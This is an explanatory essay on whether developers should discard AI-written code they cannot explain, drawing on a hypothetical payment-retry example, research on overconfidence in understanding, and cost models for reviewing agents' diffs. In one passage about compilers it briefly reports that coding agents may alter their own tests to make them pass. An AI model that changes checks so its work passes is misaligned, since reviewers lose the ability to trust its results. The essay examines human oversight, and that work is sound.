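# Whether discarding AI-written code that one cannot explain is a workable oversight practice

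## What the practice is and what it is meant to protect

Some software developers, and some of the projects they run, keep AI-written code only if the person responsible for it can explain it. If that person cannot, they study the code further, rewrite it or throw it away. This rule is a form of human oversight. It is easy to follow for a page of code and much harder for the quantities that AI now produces. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). An engineer can approve a change without being able to explain it, and the rule is meant to prevent that.

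### From a prompt to a merged change

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer maintains an online shop's payment software. Sometimes the card company's server does not respond, and the shop loses a sale. The developer gives a coding agent a written instruction, called a prompt, to retry any payment that gets no response.

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until the task is done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for one such agent, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If told to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the error messages and relevant files, edit the files and run the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Recent versions of Claude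 Code start by default in a mode where a separate classifier checks most of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user, so a developer need not watch and may not see any of the work until it is complete.

The agent returns a 600-line diff, the list of lines that a change adds, removes or alters. Google's *Small CLs*, the company's guidance on how much to put into one change, treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too many. The agent has also written automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the result, and they all pass. Most of the diff is easy to follow, but one stretch of sixty lines is not. It stores a reference number in a database before the first payment attempt, looks the number up for each later attempt, and deletes numbers more than ten minutes old. The developer can see that the code does this but cannot say what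 the numbers are for or why the limit is ten minutes.

If the developer goes ahead anyway, they commit the change, which saves it in the repository, the store of a project's files and their past versions. They then open a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the shared code. In code review, a person or a program examines the change before anyone merges it into the shared code. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, a project can block merging until the tests pass and a reviewer approves. If something goes wrong after the merge, someone can revert the change, and GitHub then opens a new pull request that undoes the old one.

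The sixty lines are meant to keep the shop from charging a customer twice when a payment goes through but the card company's reply gets lost. The code retries with the same number, and the card company ignores a second request that carries a number it has already seen. But a retry after eleven minutes finds no stored number and makes a new one, so the customer pays again. The tests finish in seconds, so they don't reach this case. Programmers call this kind of fault a silent defect because it passes the available tests and gives no outward sign.

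### The rule and its three forms

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to create the web framework Django, states the rule clearly in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). His "golden rule" for production-quality work is that he will not commit code to his repository "if I couldn't explain exactly what it does to somebody else". He was distinguishing such work from vibe coding, a term that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had coined weeks earlier for having an AI write software without looking at the code. "I don't read the diffs anymore," Karpathy wrote. Willison had no objection to vibe coding for toys and prototypes, but for serious work he wanted the developer to review the code and test it thoroughly, as well as be able to explain it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he admits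 that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production.

Willison's version is a personal habit. The developer does not have to give the explanation to anyone and is the only judge of whether it would be good enough. Vinicius Brasil, another programmer, describes a similar habit in *When I reject AI code even if it works* (2026). He rejects code when he cannot explain the approach in his own words, or when the diff is bigger than the problem.

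Several open-source projects, which publish their code and take changes from strangers, now have contribution rules that make the same demand of everyone who sends them code. They do this largely because reviewing contributions takes up maintainers' attention. In a passage from *Working in Public* that Willison quotes on his blog, Nadia Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive" when the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs its value to the project. A stranger with an agent can produce a 600-line pull request in minutes and leave all the reading to the maintainers. Requiring senders to explain their code moves some of that work back to them, at least if they are honest.

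A reviewer can also use the rule to refuse a particular change, with or without a written policy. If the reviewer of the payment code asks why the numbers expire after ten minutes and the author does not know, the reviewer can decline to merge without having found a fault. Google's guidance already lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. The reviewer wants someone to ask about the code, now and later. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the usual controls on merging developed around an author who stayed with the change and could answer questions about it, whereas an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask". The rule requires the person who submits the code to be able to answer those questions.

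### What counts as an explanation

Fully explaining code means saying in one's own words, without asking the AI again, what the code does, why it is written that way, and how it would behave if something changed. People who say they can explain their code often mean less than this, and the payment case shows how much the difference matters.

A developer might know only that the code is meant to prevent double charging. They might also know why the agent chose to store reference numbers instead of, say, asking the card company whether the first payment had gone through. They might even be able to state correctly what each of the sixty lines does, including the one that deletes old numbers, and still not see the defect. It becomes apparent when somebody asks how the code behaves when conditions change, such as when the card company is down for fifteen minutes or a colleague lengthens the wait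 between attempts.

Programming teachers have a scale for ranking explanations of code, which *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) describes. A student who explains the purpose of a piece of code ranks above one who describes it line by line, because the line-by-line answer shows knowledge of the parts but not of how they relate. Answers that cover only some parts or contain errors rank lower, and answers with nothing relevant or correct rank lowest. This order makes sense in a classroom, where the student has only the code to go on. It transfers less well to a developer who can repeat the purpose from an agent's summary without having worked it out.

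A statement of purpose can also pass a check despite being too vague. Smith and colleagues asked 366 students in an exam to name short functions, had a language model write code from each name, and tested whether that code did the same job as the original. The name "count_strings" passed for a function that counts only strings of a given length, because the model guessed the length condition. When the model had to write five versions that all passed, "count_strings" failed, but "count_same_length" still passed, though it is hardly clearer. A friendly colleague may also fill in what a statement leaves out.

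The most important condition is that the developer not ask the AI again. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that assistants often explain what their code does without explaining why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered. A developer who relies on the agent's account will tend to lack that information.

Researchers usually measure understanding by setting a task rather than asking for a free-form explanation. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students answered questions about websites they had built with AI help and then extended them without the agent. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) planted faults in code and counted how many of them people found. They also treat comprehension as relative to what the developer is trying to do, which seems right for the rule too. Knowing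 the purpose of a change is probably enough if it only alters the colour of a button, but it is not enough for code that charges people's cards.

### After a failed explanation

A developer who fails the test does not have to delete the code. The payment developer could study it, perhaps by reading the card company's documentation until the reference numbers make sense. They could ask the agent for a simpler version or for several small pull requests instead of one large one, or they could write the sixty lines by hand. They could also discard the diff, with or without a new attempt. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which examined how developers supervise agents, found them both redirecting the agent and making repairs themselves.

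In practice these mix. *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (2025) describes how Mitchell Hashimoto used an AI agent to build a whole feature for Ghostty, his terminal program. When the agent finds a fix that he does not understand, his policy is "I back it out." After repeated attempts and his own research failed to fix one display bug, he moved the affected notice to another part of the window. Later the agent wrote working code for the update mechanism, but he threw all of it away because he could see that the approach was wrong. He studied the discarded code and found the cause, a badly arranged piece of the program that the new code depended on. He restructured that piece by hand and put the agent back to work.

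A developer can still learn something from a diff they discard. Brasil says that more often than not he rejects everything and starts over. He credits himself for the better second result, since the model is the same but he has had time to think about the problem. This is one programmer's impression, but it suggests that a first attempt is sometimes useful because it helps the developer understand the task.

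### What the rule is supposed to protect

Human oversight of code consists of the abilities to judge what an AI has made, stop the AI, undo what it has done, and answer for the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer reliably reduces risk only if they have causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowledge that the risk is there and which action would help), self-control and fitting intentions. Judging requires epistemic access, while stopping and undoing are kinds of causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions concern whether the person will use these abilities, which becomes important when a deadline is near.

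The rule does little to help people stop an AI or keep its code out of a project. A user can halt Claude Code with one key, and a reviewer can refuse a merge, without understanding the code. Undoing changes also depends mainly on tools. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and a project can revert a merged change. But someone has to notice the problem first, and according to Anthropic's manual, the snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Reverting the payment code would remove the defect but would not refund the customers who were charged twice.

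The ability to explain code ought to count when someone judges it or answers for it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, notes that moral responsibility typically requires a person to have contributed to the outcome (the causal condition) and to have been in a position to know about it (the epistemic condition). Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. The developer who merges the sixty lines has plainly contributed to the outcome. It is more doubtful whether they knew enough to answer for it, although ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who noticed their own ignorance and merged anyway. The agent cannot be accountable in their place and, as Willison remarks, has no professional reputation to lose.

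The EU's AI Act contains a related requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under its human-oversight provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article does not cover coding tools in general, and it does not require anyone to discard code they cannot explain. Its obligations also do not apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that recent amendments moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for another.

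Teams that merge code without understanding it build up comprehension debt. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for working code that teams accepted before they could explain, modify and maintain it safely. In *Comprehension Debt* (2026), the programmer Addy Osmani uses it more broadly, for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. The rule directly addresses the debt Lyu and colleagues describe, because it applies when a team decides whether to accept code. It does much less about Osmani's gap, which also widens when people forget what they knew or leave the company.

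So far, this section has described what the rule would do if it worked. Judging whether it works requires evidence on four questions. The first is whether people can tell if they understand a piece of code, since a developer who is wrongly confident will always pass their own test. The second is whether understanding catches faults. The payment developer might have explained all sixty lines fluently and still charged the customers twice. The third is whether people keep the rule under pressure. One student in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) blamed the deadline and the volume of code for having spent little time reviewing what the agent wrote, and professionals have deadlines too. The fourth is whether the rule is worth the time it takes, which might have gone into better tests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep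 up with agents.

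## Whether being able to explain code is evidence that it is sound

People who discard AI-written code they cannot explain usually have two reasons. The first is that a team can maintain code only if somebody on the team understands it, an argument much older than coding agents. The second is that they think code somebody can explain is less likely to be wrong. This second argument depends on how well people judge their own understanding, and on whether sound code is easier to explain than faulty code.

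### What a program loses when nobody understands it

The best-known argument about maintenance is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) by the computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur held that the main thing programmers produce is a "theory" of the program, and that the program's text is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, explain why it is the way it is, and respond sensibly to requests to change it. In the payment code, such a person would know that a reference number stands for one customer's decision to pay once, and would either know the reason for the ten-minute limit or notice that there wasn't one. That knowledge is very nearly what a full explanation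 of the code requires.

Naur drew his evidence from two cases he knew first-hand or second-hand. In one, a team had written a compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second team had the full program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first team. Even so, several of its main proposals made no use of facilities that the documents covered at length, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The first team saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

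The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design relied almost entirely on the annotated program text and what they already knew to find faults. Groups that ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff on how to use it, but they regularly got stuck on problems that those programmers could solve easily.

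Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory, the understanding needed to explain and modify it, breaks up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a diff that no person can explain is dead from the start, unless the agent that wrote it holds the theory.

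It would be risky to assume that being able to explain code is evidence that it is sound. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, gave agents two pieces of code with shared logic and asked them to move whatever was equivalent into a common parent while preserving every difference. Accuracy fell as the amount of code grew, even though the necessary edits stayed small. The agents relied too heavily on names and had trouble isolating single-line differences. They did far better on tasks where they could write a script to do the searching, and were often close to perfect at the largest sizes. Stronger models have appeared since, so the limit has probably moved. But an agent also loses most of what it has worked out about the code when its session ends.

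Naur recommended discarding dead programs. He called building a theory to fit existing text "difficult, frustrating, and time consuming", and thought a new team would do better to solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost and possibly a lower one. He gave no figures for this. His advice supports throwing unexplained code away rather than studying it until one can explain it, since studying it means reconstructing a theory from text. This objection to studying the code is weaker for a small diff in a program the developer already knows well, because the developer has most of the theory and only has to see where the change fits, as the first compiler team could.

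Naur's cases are about changing programs, however, and a program that nobody understands may be entirely correct. Trying to explain code can still reveal faults, because a developer who wants to say how it would behave if something changed has to think about inputs that the automated tests may leave out. In looking for a reason why the limit is ten minutes, the payment developer may realise that no limit is safe if a retry can come after it. Such questions have good answers more often when the code is sound than when it is faulty, so failing to find one is some evidence of a fault.

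### The illusion of explanatory depth

This argument assumes that developers can tell whether they have found a good answer. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. After that, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

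People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before, and this held in several variations of the experiment. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Code is a mechanism, so a developer who feels able to explain it but hasn't tried is probably overconfident.

The same experiments suggest that making people write the explanation out is a partial remedy. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* cites earlier work in which careful reflection on an explanation also lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but by less than writing one did. Willison's golden rule asks only whether he could explain the code to somebody else, and a developer who answers that in their head gets a weaker check than one who has to write the explanation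 down. One attempt also doesn't seem to be enough. When Wilson brought participants back after a week, explaining devices lowered their ratings again, and by more than the first time.

Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, which Wilson mentions as another possible cause. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one next time, whatever happens in between. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* contains some evidence that this is not the only cause. Ratings dropped most where people's explanations fell furthest short of how well they had thought they understood the item. This correlation held only for items they had explained, yet Wilson found that ratings dropped even more for devices that participants had not tried to explain. A sudden loss of confidence is therefore a poor guide to which piece of code a developer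 has misunderstood.

Expertise offers only limited protection against overestimating one's understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately but overrated it for topics from their own college major, because they had not noticed how much detail they had forgotten. A senior developer returning to payment code after a few years could easily make the same mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, so constant access to an agent may make the problem worse. This is a good reason to ask developers to explain code without the agent's help.

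People can partly tell how well they understand code. In an analysis from *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who thought they understood their agent-written code better scored higher on questions about it. All 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But people can correctly rank how well they understand different programs and still overestimate their understanding of all of them, and the rule depends on how much understanding they think is enough to explain the code.

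### Accurate explanations of faulty code

Someone can also explain every line of code correctly and still miss a fault that lies in what the code leaves out. For example, the simplest way to retry a payment is to send the same request again when no reply comes. Those few lines are easy to explain, but they can charge the customer twice if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost. No line looks odd enough to prompt a question about the missing safeguard.

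Missing permission checks and missing backups are hard to notice when explaining code, because the explanation covers only the code that is there. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform where one report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Code deliberately disguised as harmless can also be easy to explain, since its author will have given it a plausible purpose.

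Experiments are needed to establish how often people miss such faults, but a calculation with invented numbers can show how much depends on the answer. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The developer can explain 90% of the sound changes and 60% of the faulty ones, and discards the rest. They keep 810 sound changes and 60 faulty ones, which lowers the fault rate from 10% to 6.9%. They discard 13% of all the changes and remove 40% of the faults, but 90 of the 130 discarded changes (69%) are sound.

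Now suppose that agents begin to write sound code that is harder to follow, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar libraries or clever shortcuts. The developer can explain only 60% of it, the same share as for faulty code. The rule now makes them discard 40% of all changes, and 90% of those are sound. Among the changes they keep, the fault rate is 10%, the same as if they had kept every change or discarded 40% at random.

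Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty, *s* the share of sound changes that the developer can explain, and *f* the share of faulty changes that they can explain. If the developer keeps only the changes they can explain, the fault rate among those is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*). If *f* equals *s*, this rate is *p*, so being able to explain a change is no evidence of whether it is sound. If *f* is larger than *s*, the kept changes have a higher fault rate than those the agent submitted. This could happen when the faulty version is the simple one, such as a few lines that just send a payment again.

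The table adds two more invented cases. In one, an overconfident developer believes they can explain almost everything. In the other, a colleague asks how the code would behave under different conditions, which makes the test harder to pass for all changes, especially faulty ones.

| Invented case | Sound changes explained | Faulty changes explained | Changes discarded | Faults removed | Share of discards that were sound | Fault rate among changes kept |
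|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that is fairly easy to follow | 90% | 60% | 13% | 40% | 69% | 6.9% |
| Sound code that is harder to follow | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Overconfident developer | 98% | 95% | 2.3% | 5% | 78% | 9.7% |
| Colleague asks about changed conditions | 80% | 30% | 25% | 70% | 72% | 4% |

The overconfident developer discards very little code and removes almost no faults. Questioning by a colleague leads to the removal of far more faults, but a quarter of the changes are discarded. In all four cases most of the discarded code was sound, because most of the code was sound to begin with.

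These figures count only faults, so discarding a sound change that nobody can explain counts as waste. If Naur was right, the team had good reason to refuse that change anyway. The figures also leave out developers who study a puzzling change and find the fault instead of discarding the change.

### Why compilers are a poor precedent

If being able to explain code is an uneven guide to its quality, perhaps developers should stop reading it and find another basis for trust. They have already done this with the machine instructions that compilers produce, which hardly anyone reads. Ferris and Bonilla trace the change to the 1950s, when the FORTRAN compiler replaced large amounts of handwritten machine code. Checking every instruction became less practical, and engineers gradually developed other methods.

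Engineers have tested compilers with conformance suites, which are standard collections of test programs for a given language. Researchers have also used mathematical proof, which they applied to a compiler for arithmetic expressions as early as 1967 and much later to realistic compilers. Such a proof shows that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. Translation validation is less ambitious and checks one translation at a time by comparing the program with its compiled version. Engineers also feed randomly generated programs to several compilers and compare the results. If two compilers disagree about what a well-defined program should do, at least one of them is wrong.

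All of these methods need an exact statement of what the output should do. For a compiler, the source program provides one, but a coding agent usually has only a sentence or two in English. The instruction to retry any payment that gets no response does not mention double charging, so the agent has to guess that the shop wants to avoid it. As Ferris and Bonilla point out, agents also act in environments whose state changes, and they may alter their own tests. A compiler can't edit a failing conformance suite to make it pass.

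Comparing several agents' work is also less informative than comparing compilers' output. Two agents may reasonably choose different designs, so a disagreement does not prove that either is wrong. If both overlook double charging, their agreement is misleading. Many people also use the same compiler for years and report its faults, whereas each diff from an agent is new.

Programmers still needed to understand their programs after compilers were introduced. They could stop reading machine instructions because they understood the source code. With coding agents, the equivalent would be for programmers to stop reading the code but understand a shorter, more exact statement of what it must do.

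### What a proof settles

A specification is a statement of what code should do. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms every logical step in the argument that the code meets its specification. Such a proof can cover every input the specification allows, whereas tests cover the inputs somebody thought of. Nobody has to follow the proof or, in principle, read the code.

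But the proof does not show that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose the specification for the payment code forbids the shop from charging a customer twice under the same reference number. The code meets it, provided the card company ignores repeated numbers. The late retry that charges the customer again uses a new number, so it does not breach the specification. The specification should have required at most one charge per order. Only somebody who knows what the reference numbers are for can notice this mistake, and the payment developer could not explain their purpose.

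There is some evidence that people find this kind of judgement hard even for very short statements. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied assertions, which are lines that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. In their opening example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model writes an assertion requiring that, whenever the function returns true, the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold.

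The reasonable-looking assertion places no condition on the answer "no", so a function that always answered "no" would provably satisfy it. The assertion also ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer for a list that contains the same number twice and no other numbers close together.

The experiment gave 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with an assertion for every function, and asked whether the assertion correctly described what the function did. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was roughly four out of five in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions in English did not help overall. Poor comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and people who saw them were more confident than people who saw no comment.

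The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but Kaufman and colleagues measured a weakness in the readers. A follow-up with ten developers suggested that readers overlook some errors partly because they often check the assertion against the documentation clause by clause. A team that relies on proofs would therefore do well to apply the rule to its specifications, which are usually shorter than the code. The colleague's questions about changed conditions work just as well on specifications.

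### Supervisors who lose the skill they need

People need skill to judge code or specifications, and they may lose that skill if agents do most of the programming. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process and leave an operator to watch it and take over when something goes wrong. But an operator who mostly watches gets little practice, and people acquire this sort of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens, and retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were doing well because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

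Software may be in a similar position. Many of the developers who now approve agents' changes learned by writing code themselves, and the share of changes they can explain may fall as they and their successors write less. The rule could slow this decline, since explaining code is a form of practice, though probably a weaker one than writing it. Bainbridge thought that people who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises would not understand or remember much of it. She also doubted the traditional practice of making operators write a log to keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer could fill in a compulsory explanation box on a pull request just as inattentively.

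Not all of her argument carries over. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, but a developer can choose when to review a diff. Her point about speed is more relevant. When a computer makes decisions faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable on the whole.

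Bainbridge concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a rate they can follow, even when this is less efficient. For coding agents, that would mean smaller diffs, plainer code, and sometimes slower programs. In the invented example, it would move the developer from the second row of the table back towards the first, where failing to explain a change was at least some evidence against it.

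## What it costs to study, rewrite or discard code

Asking agents for smaller diffs and plainer code slows a team down somewhat, and studying, rewriting or replacing unexplained code takes developers' time. A small model shows when that time is well spent. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen to be easy to work with.

### Studying the code or starting again

Suppose the payment developer would need *R* hours to understand the sixty puzzling lines as they stand. The developer could instead discard them and ask the agent for another version. Each new version takes *g* hours of the developer's time to produce and *r* hours to read, and *p* is now the chance that the developer can explain it. If *p* is the same for every attempt, getting an explainable version takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time for discarding is (*g* + *r*)/*p* hours. Discarding makes sense when this is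 less than *R*.

If *g* is 0.2, *r* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, each attempt takes an hour and the developer needs two on average, so discarding and replacing the code takes an expected 2 hours. The developer should study the code if an hour with the card company's documentation would make the reference numbers clear, and discard it if that would take three hours.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost of discarding |
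|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| Producing a new version takes no time (*g* = 0) | 1.6 hours |
| Reading takes half as long (*r* = 0.4) | 1.2 hours |
| The developer can explain 80% of new versions | 1.25 hours |
| The developer can explain 25% of new versions | 4 hours |

Writing the code by hand is slower but more certain, since people can usually explain what they have just written. If writing it takes three hours, this is a better choice than asking the agent again only when *p* is below a third.

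Good figures for *p* are hard to find. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding-agent sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in commits. But developers drop code for many reasons besides not understanding it.

### Second attempts

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in *Continue or Restart?*, in which agents tried to resolve software issues, often the same issue several times. They measured how strongly outcomes clustered by issue and found values between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means that attempts at the same issue always succeed or fail together. Success meant passing tests, but explainability may well cluster too, because some problems are harder to solve with simple code.

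Because of this, a failed first attempt makes the second more likely to fail. Suppose the developer can explain 80% of versions for half of all tasks and 20% for the other half. The average is still 50%, but discarding versions until one is explainable now takes an expected 3.1 hours or so instead of 2, because a hard task takes five attempts on average. After one failure, the task is four times as likely to be hard as easy, and the expected remaining time rises to 4.25 hours. A developer who has already discarded one version should therefore be more willing to study the next.

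It also helps to keep a discarded diff where the next attempt can find it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small model to stop runs that looked likely to fail and then had the same agent try again. Restarting from scratch barely raised the share of issues resolved, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect the abandoned edits and choose whether to use them, the share rose to 71.8%.

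The timing of a restart also matters. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting failed runs at a well-chosen point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming nobody interrupted runs that were going to succeed. When AI judges chose the point, the rate fell slightly. Srinivasan's team found that letting a run continue beat restarting it in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule. These comparisons include the agent's computing budget but not the developer's time. Still, they are evidence against discarding work halfway on a hunch.

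Asking the agent to repair its code is often a sensible first step. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that the first round of repair brought the largest gain for every model it tested, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found diminishing returns across several repair tools. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) estimated that most of the older models it tested lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, and proposed clearing the conversation and starting afresh. These studies also scored code by tests, so for code that works but puzzles its owner, asking once for a simpler version and then starting afresh is a reasonable guess at the best order.

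None of this research includes a developer who learns between attempts, as Brasil says he does. After puzzling over the reference numbers, the payment developer might tell the agent that the shop must never charge twice for one order, and would know what to look for in the result. If that raised *p* to 0.7 and cut *r* to 0.5, the expected time would fall from 2 hours to 1.

Replacing discarded code can also introduce new faults, and the discarded version may have been sound. The replacement needs the same careful reading, but a developer who now feels familiar with the problem may be tempted to skip it.

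### When the stakes justify the cost

Whether this work is worth doing depends on how much harm a fault would do. Let *q* be the chance that the change contains a serious fault, *L* the harm it would do, in hours, and *c* the share of such faults that explaining the code would catch. The expected saving is *c* × *q* × *L*. By this estimate, the rule is worthwhile when the saving exceeds the smaller of *R* and (*g* + *r*)/*p*.

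Suppose *q* is 0.02, *c* is 0.4 and following the rule takes 2 hours. The rule then breaks even when a serious fault would do 250 hours of harm. In a private script that sorts holiday photos, a fault might waste five hours, so the expected saving is under three minutes and the rule is not worth following. In the shop, the late retry might charge 3,000 customers twice. If staff need fifteen minutes to trace and refund each one, that is 750 hours, not counting the customers' own trouble. The expected saving is then 6 hours, three times as long as the rule takes to follow.

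Bhati draws the same contrast between a documentation edit, which might need few checks before release, and a payment path, which might need many. A team that applied the rule equally to both would waste time on the documentation edit.

The break-even point depends heavily on *q* and *c*, and the team probably knows neither. It rises to 1,000 hours either if explaining catches only a tenth of serious faults or if only one change in 200 has such a fault. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) offers a little evidence that *q* is low, because engineers reverted AI-generated code less often than human-written code once it was in production. But engineers won't revert code for a defect nobody has noticed. The AI-generated changes had also drawn 1.92 times as many review comments that authors had to resolve before submission, so reviewers may have removed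 many faults earlier, at the price of extra work.

The relevant *q* is the one for changes the developer cannot explain, which may be well above the average. Suppose again that the developer can explain 90% of sound changes and 60% of faulty ones. If 2% of all changes have a serious fault, then about 7.5% of the unexplained changes have one, and the break-even point drops from 250 hours to about 66. If the developer can explain sound and faulty changes equally often, the break-even point stays at 250 hours.

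Counting only the faults caught slightly overstates the benefit of discarding code, because the replacement may also have a serious fault. It also leaves out other benefits of the rule. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, argues that an experienced engineer's confusion is itself a finding, because it means the code is too complex, the abstraction is wrong or the intent is unclear. That is useful to know even when the code has no fault.

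A team that skips the study also only postpones some of the work. If there is an even chance that somebody will later have to spend the same 2 hours understanding the code to change it, studying it now adds only 1 hour on average, and the break-even point halves to 125. This assumes that whoever studies it now will still be around and remember it. Reading code early can also save time on later repairs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used data from programming courses and concluded that developers could review their own work before testing it without spending more time overall. Those developers were reading code they had written themselves, though.

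### Cheap to write, slow to read

Some developers think that coding agents have made discarding code take almost no effort. A post by the company ChatBotKit describes deleting pull requests for very minor reasons, because "not obviously good" is now sufficient to reject them when a replacement takes minutes. The post concedes that reading is now the part that takes the most effort. Osmani (2026) builds *Agentic Code Review* around this problem, arguing that review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, and that they no longer have this advantage with agents.

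The model mostly supports Osmani. Cutting generation time to zero lowers the expected time for discarding only from 2 hours to 1.6, because the developer still has to read every version.

If the developer can dismiss a hopeless version in 0.1 hours and reads only the good ones in full, the expected time for ChatBotKit's approach falls to 1.3 hours, with the other numbers unchanged. But a glance only shows whether code looks right, and the few lines that simply send a payment again look fine. Quick rejection therefore saves time only on visibly bad code, and the developer still has to read plausible code.

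One person can study only so much code. Suppose agents write 10,000 lines a week for a developer who can carefully read 300 lines an hour. Reading it all takes about 33 hours, most of a working week. If the developer discards half of what they read, they must read 20,000 lines to keep 10,000, which takes about 67 hours.

Three hundred lines an hour is a reasonable middle figure for reviewing code, but published rates vary widely. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommends staying below 300–500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time. Its data came from a company that sells review software. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) infers a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour from general practice in code inspections. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization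 Strategies* (2013) covered about 630 lines an hour, counting blank lines and comments, using checklists that pointed them to certain parts of the code. At these rates, 10,000 lines would take between 16 and 100 hours.

Reading faster does not overcome the limit, because faster readers find fewer errors. The spreadsheet paper cites a study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. Finding an error also slows people down, which may explain part of the difference. All these speeds come from people looking for faults in code that other people wrote. Explaining an agent's code may take longer, and according to a post on threedots.tech, reviewing such code is much harder than reviewing one's own.

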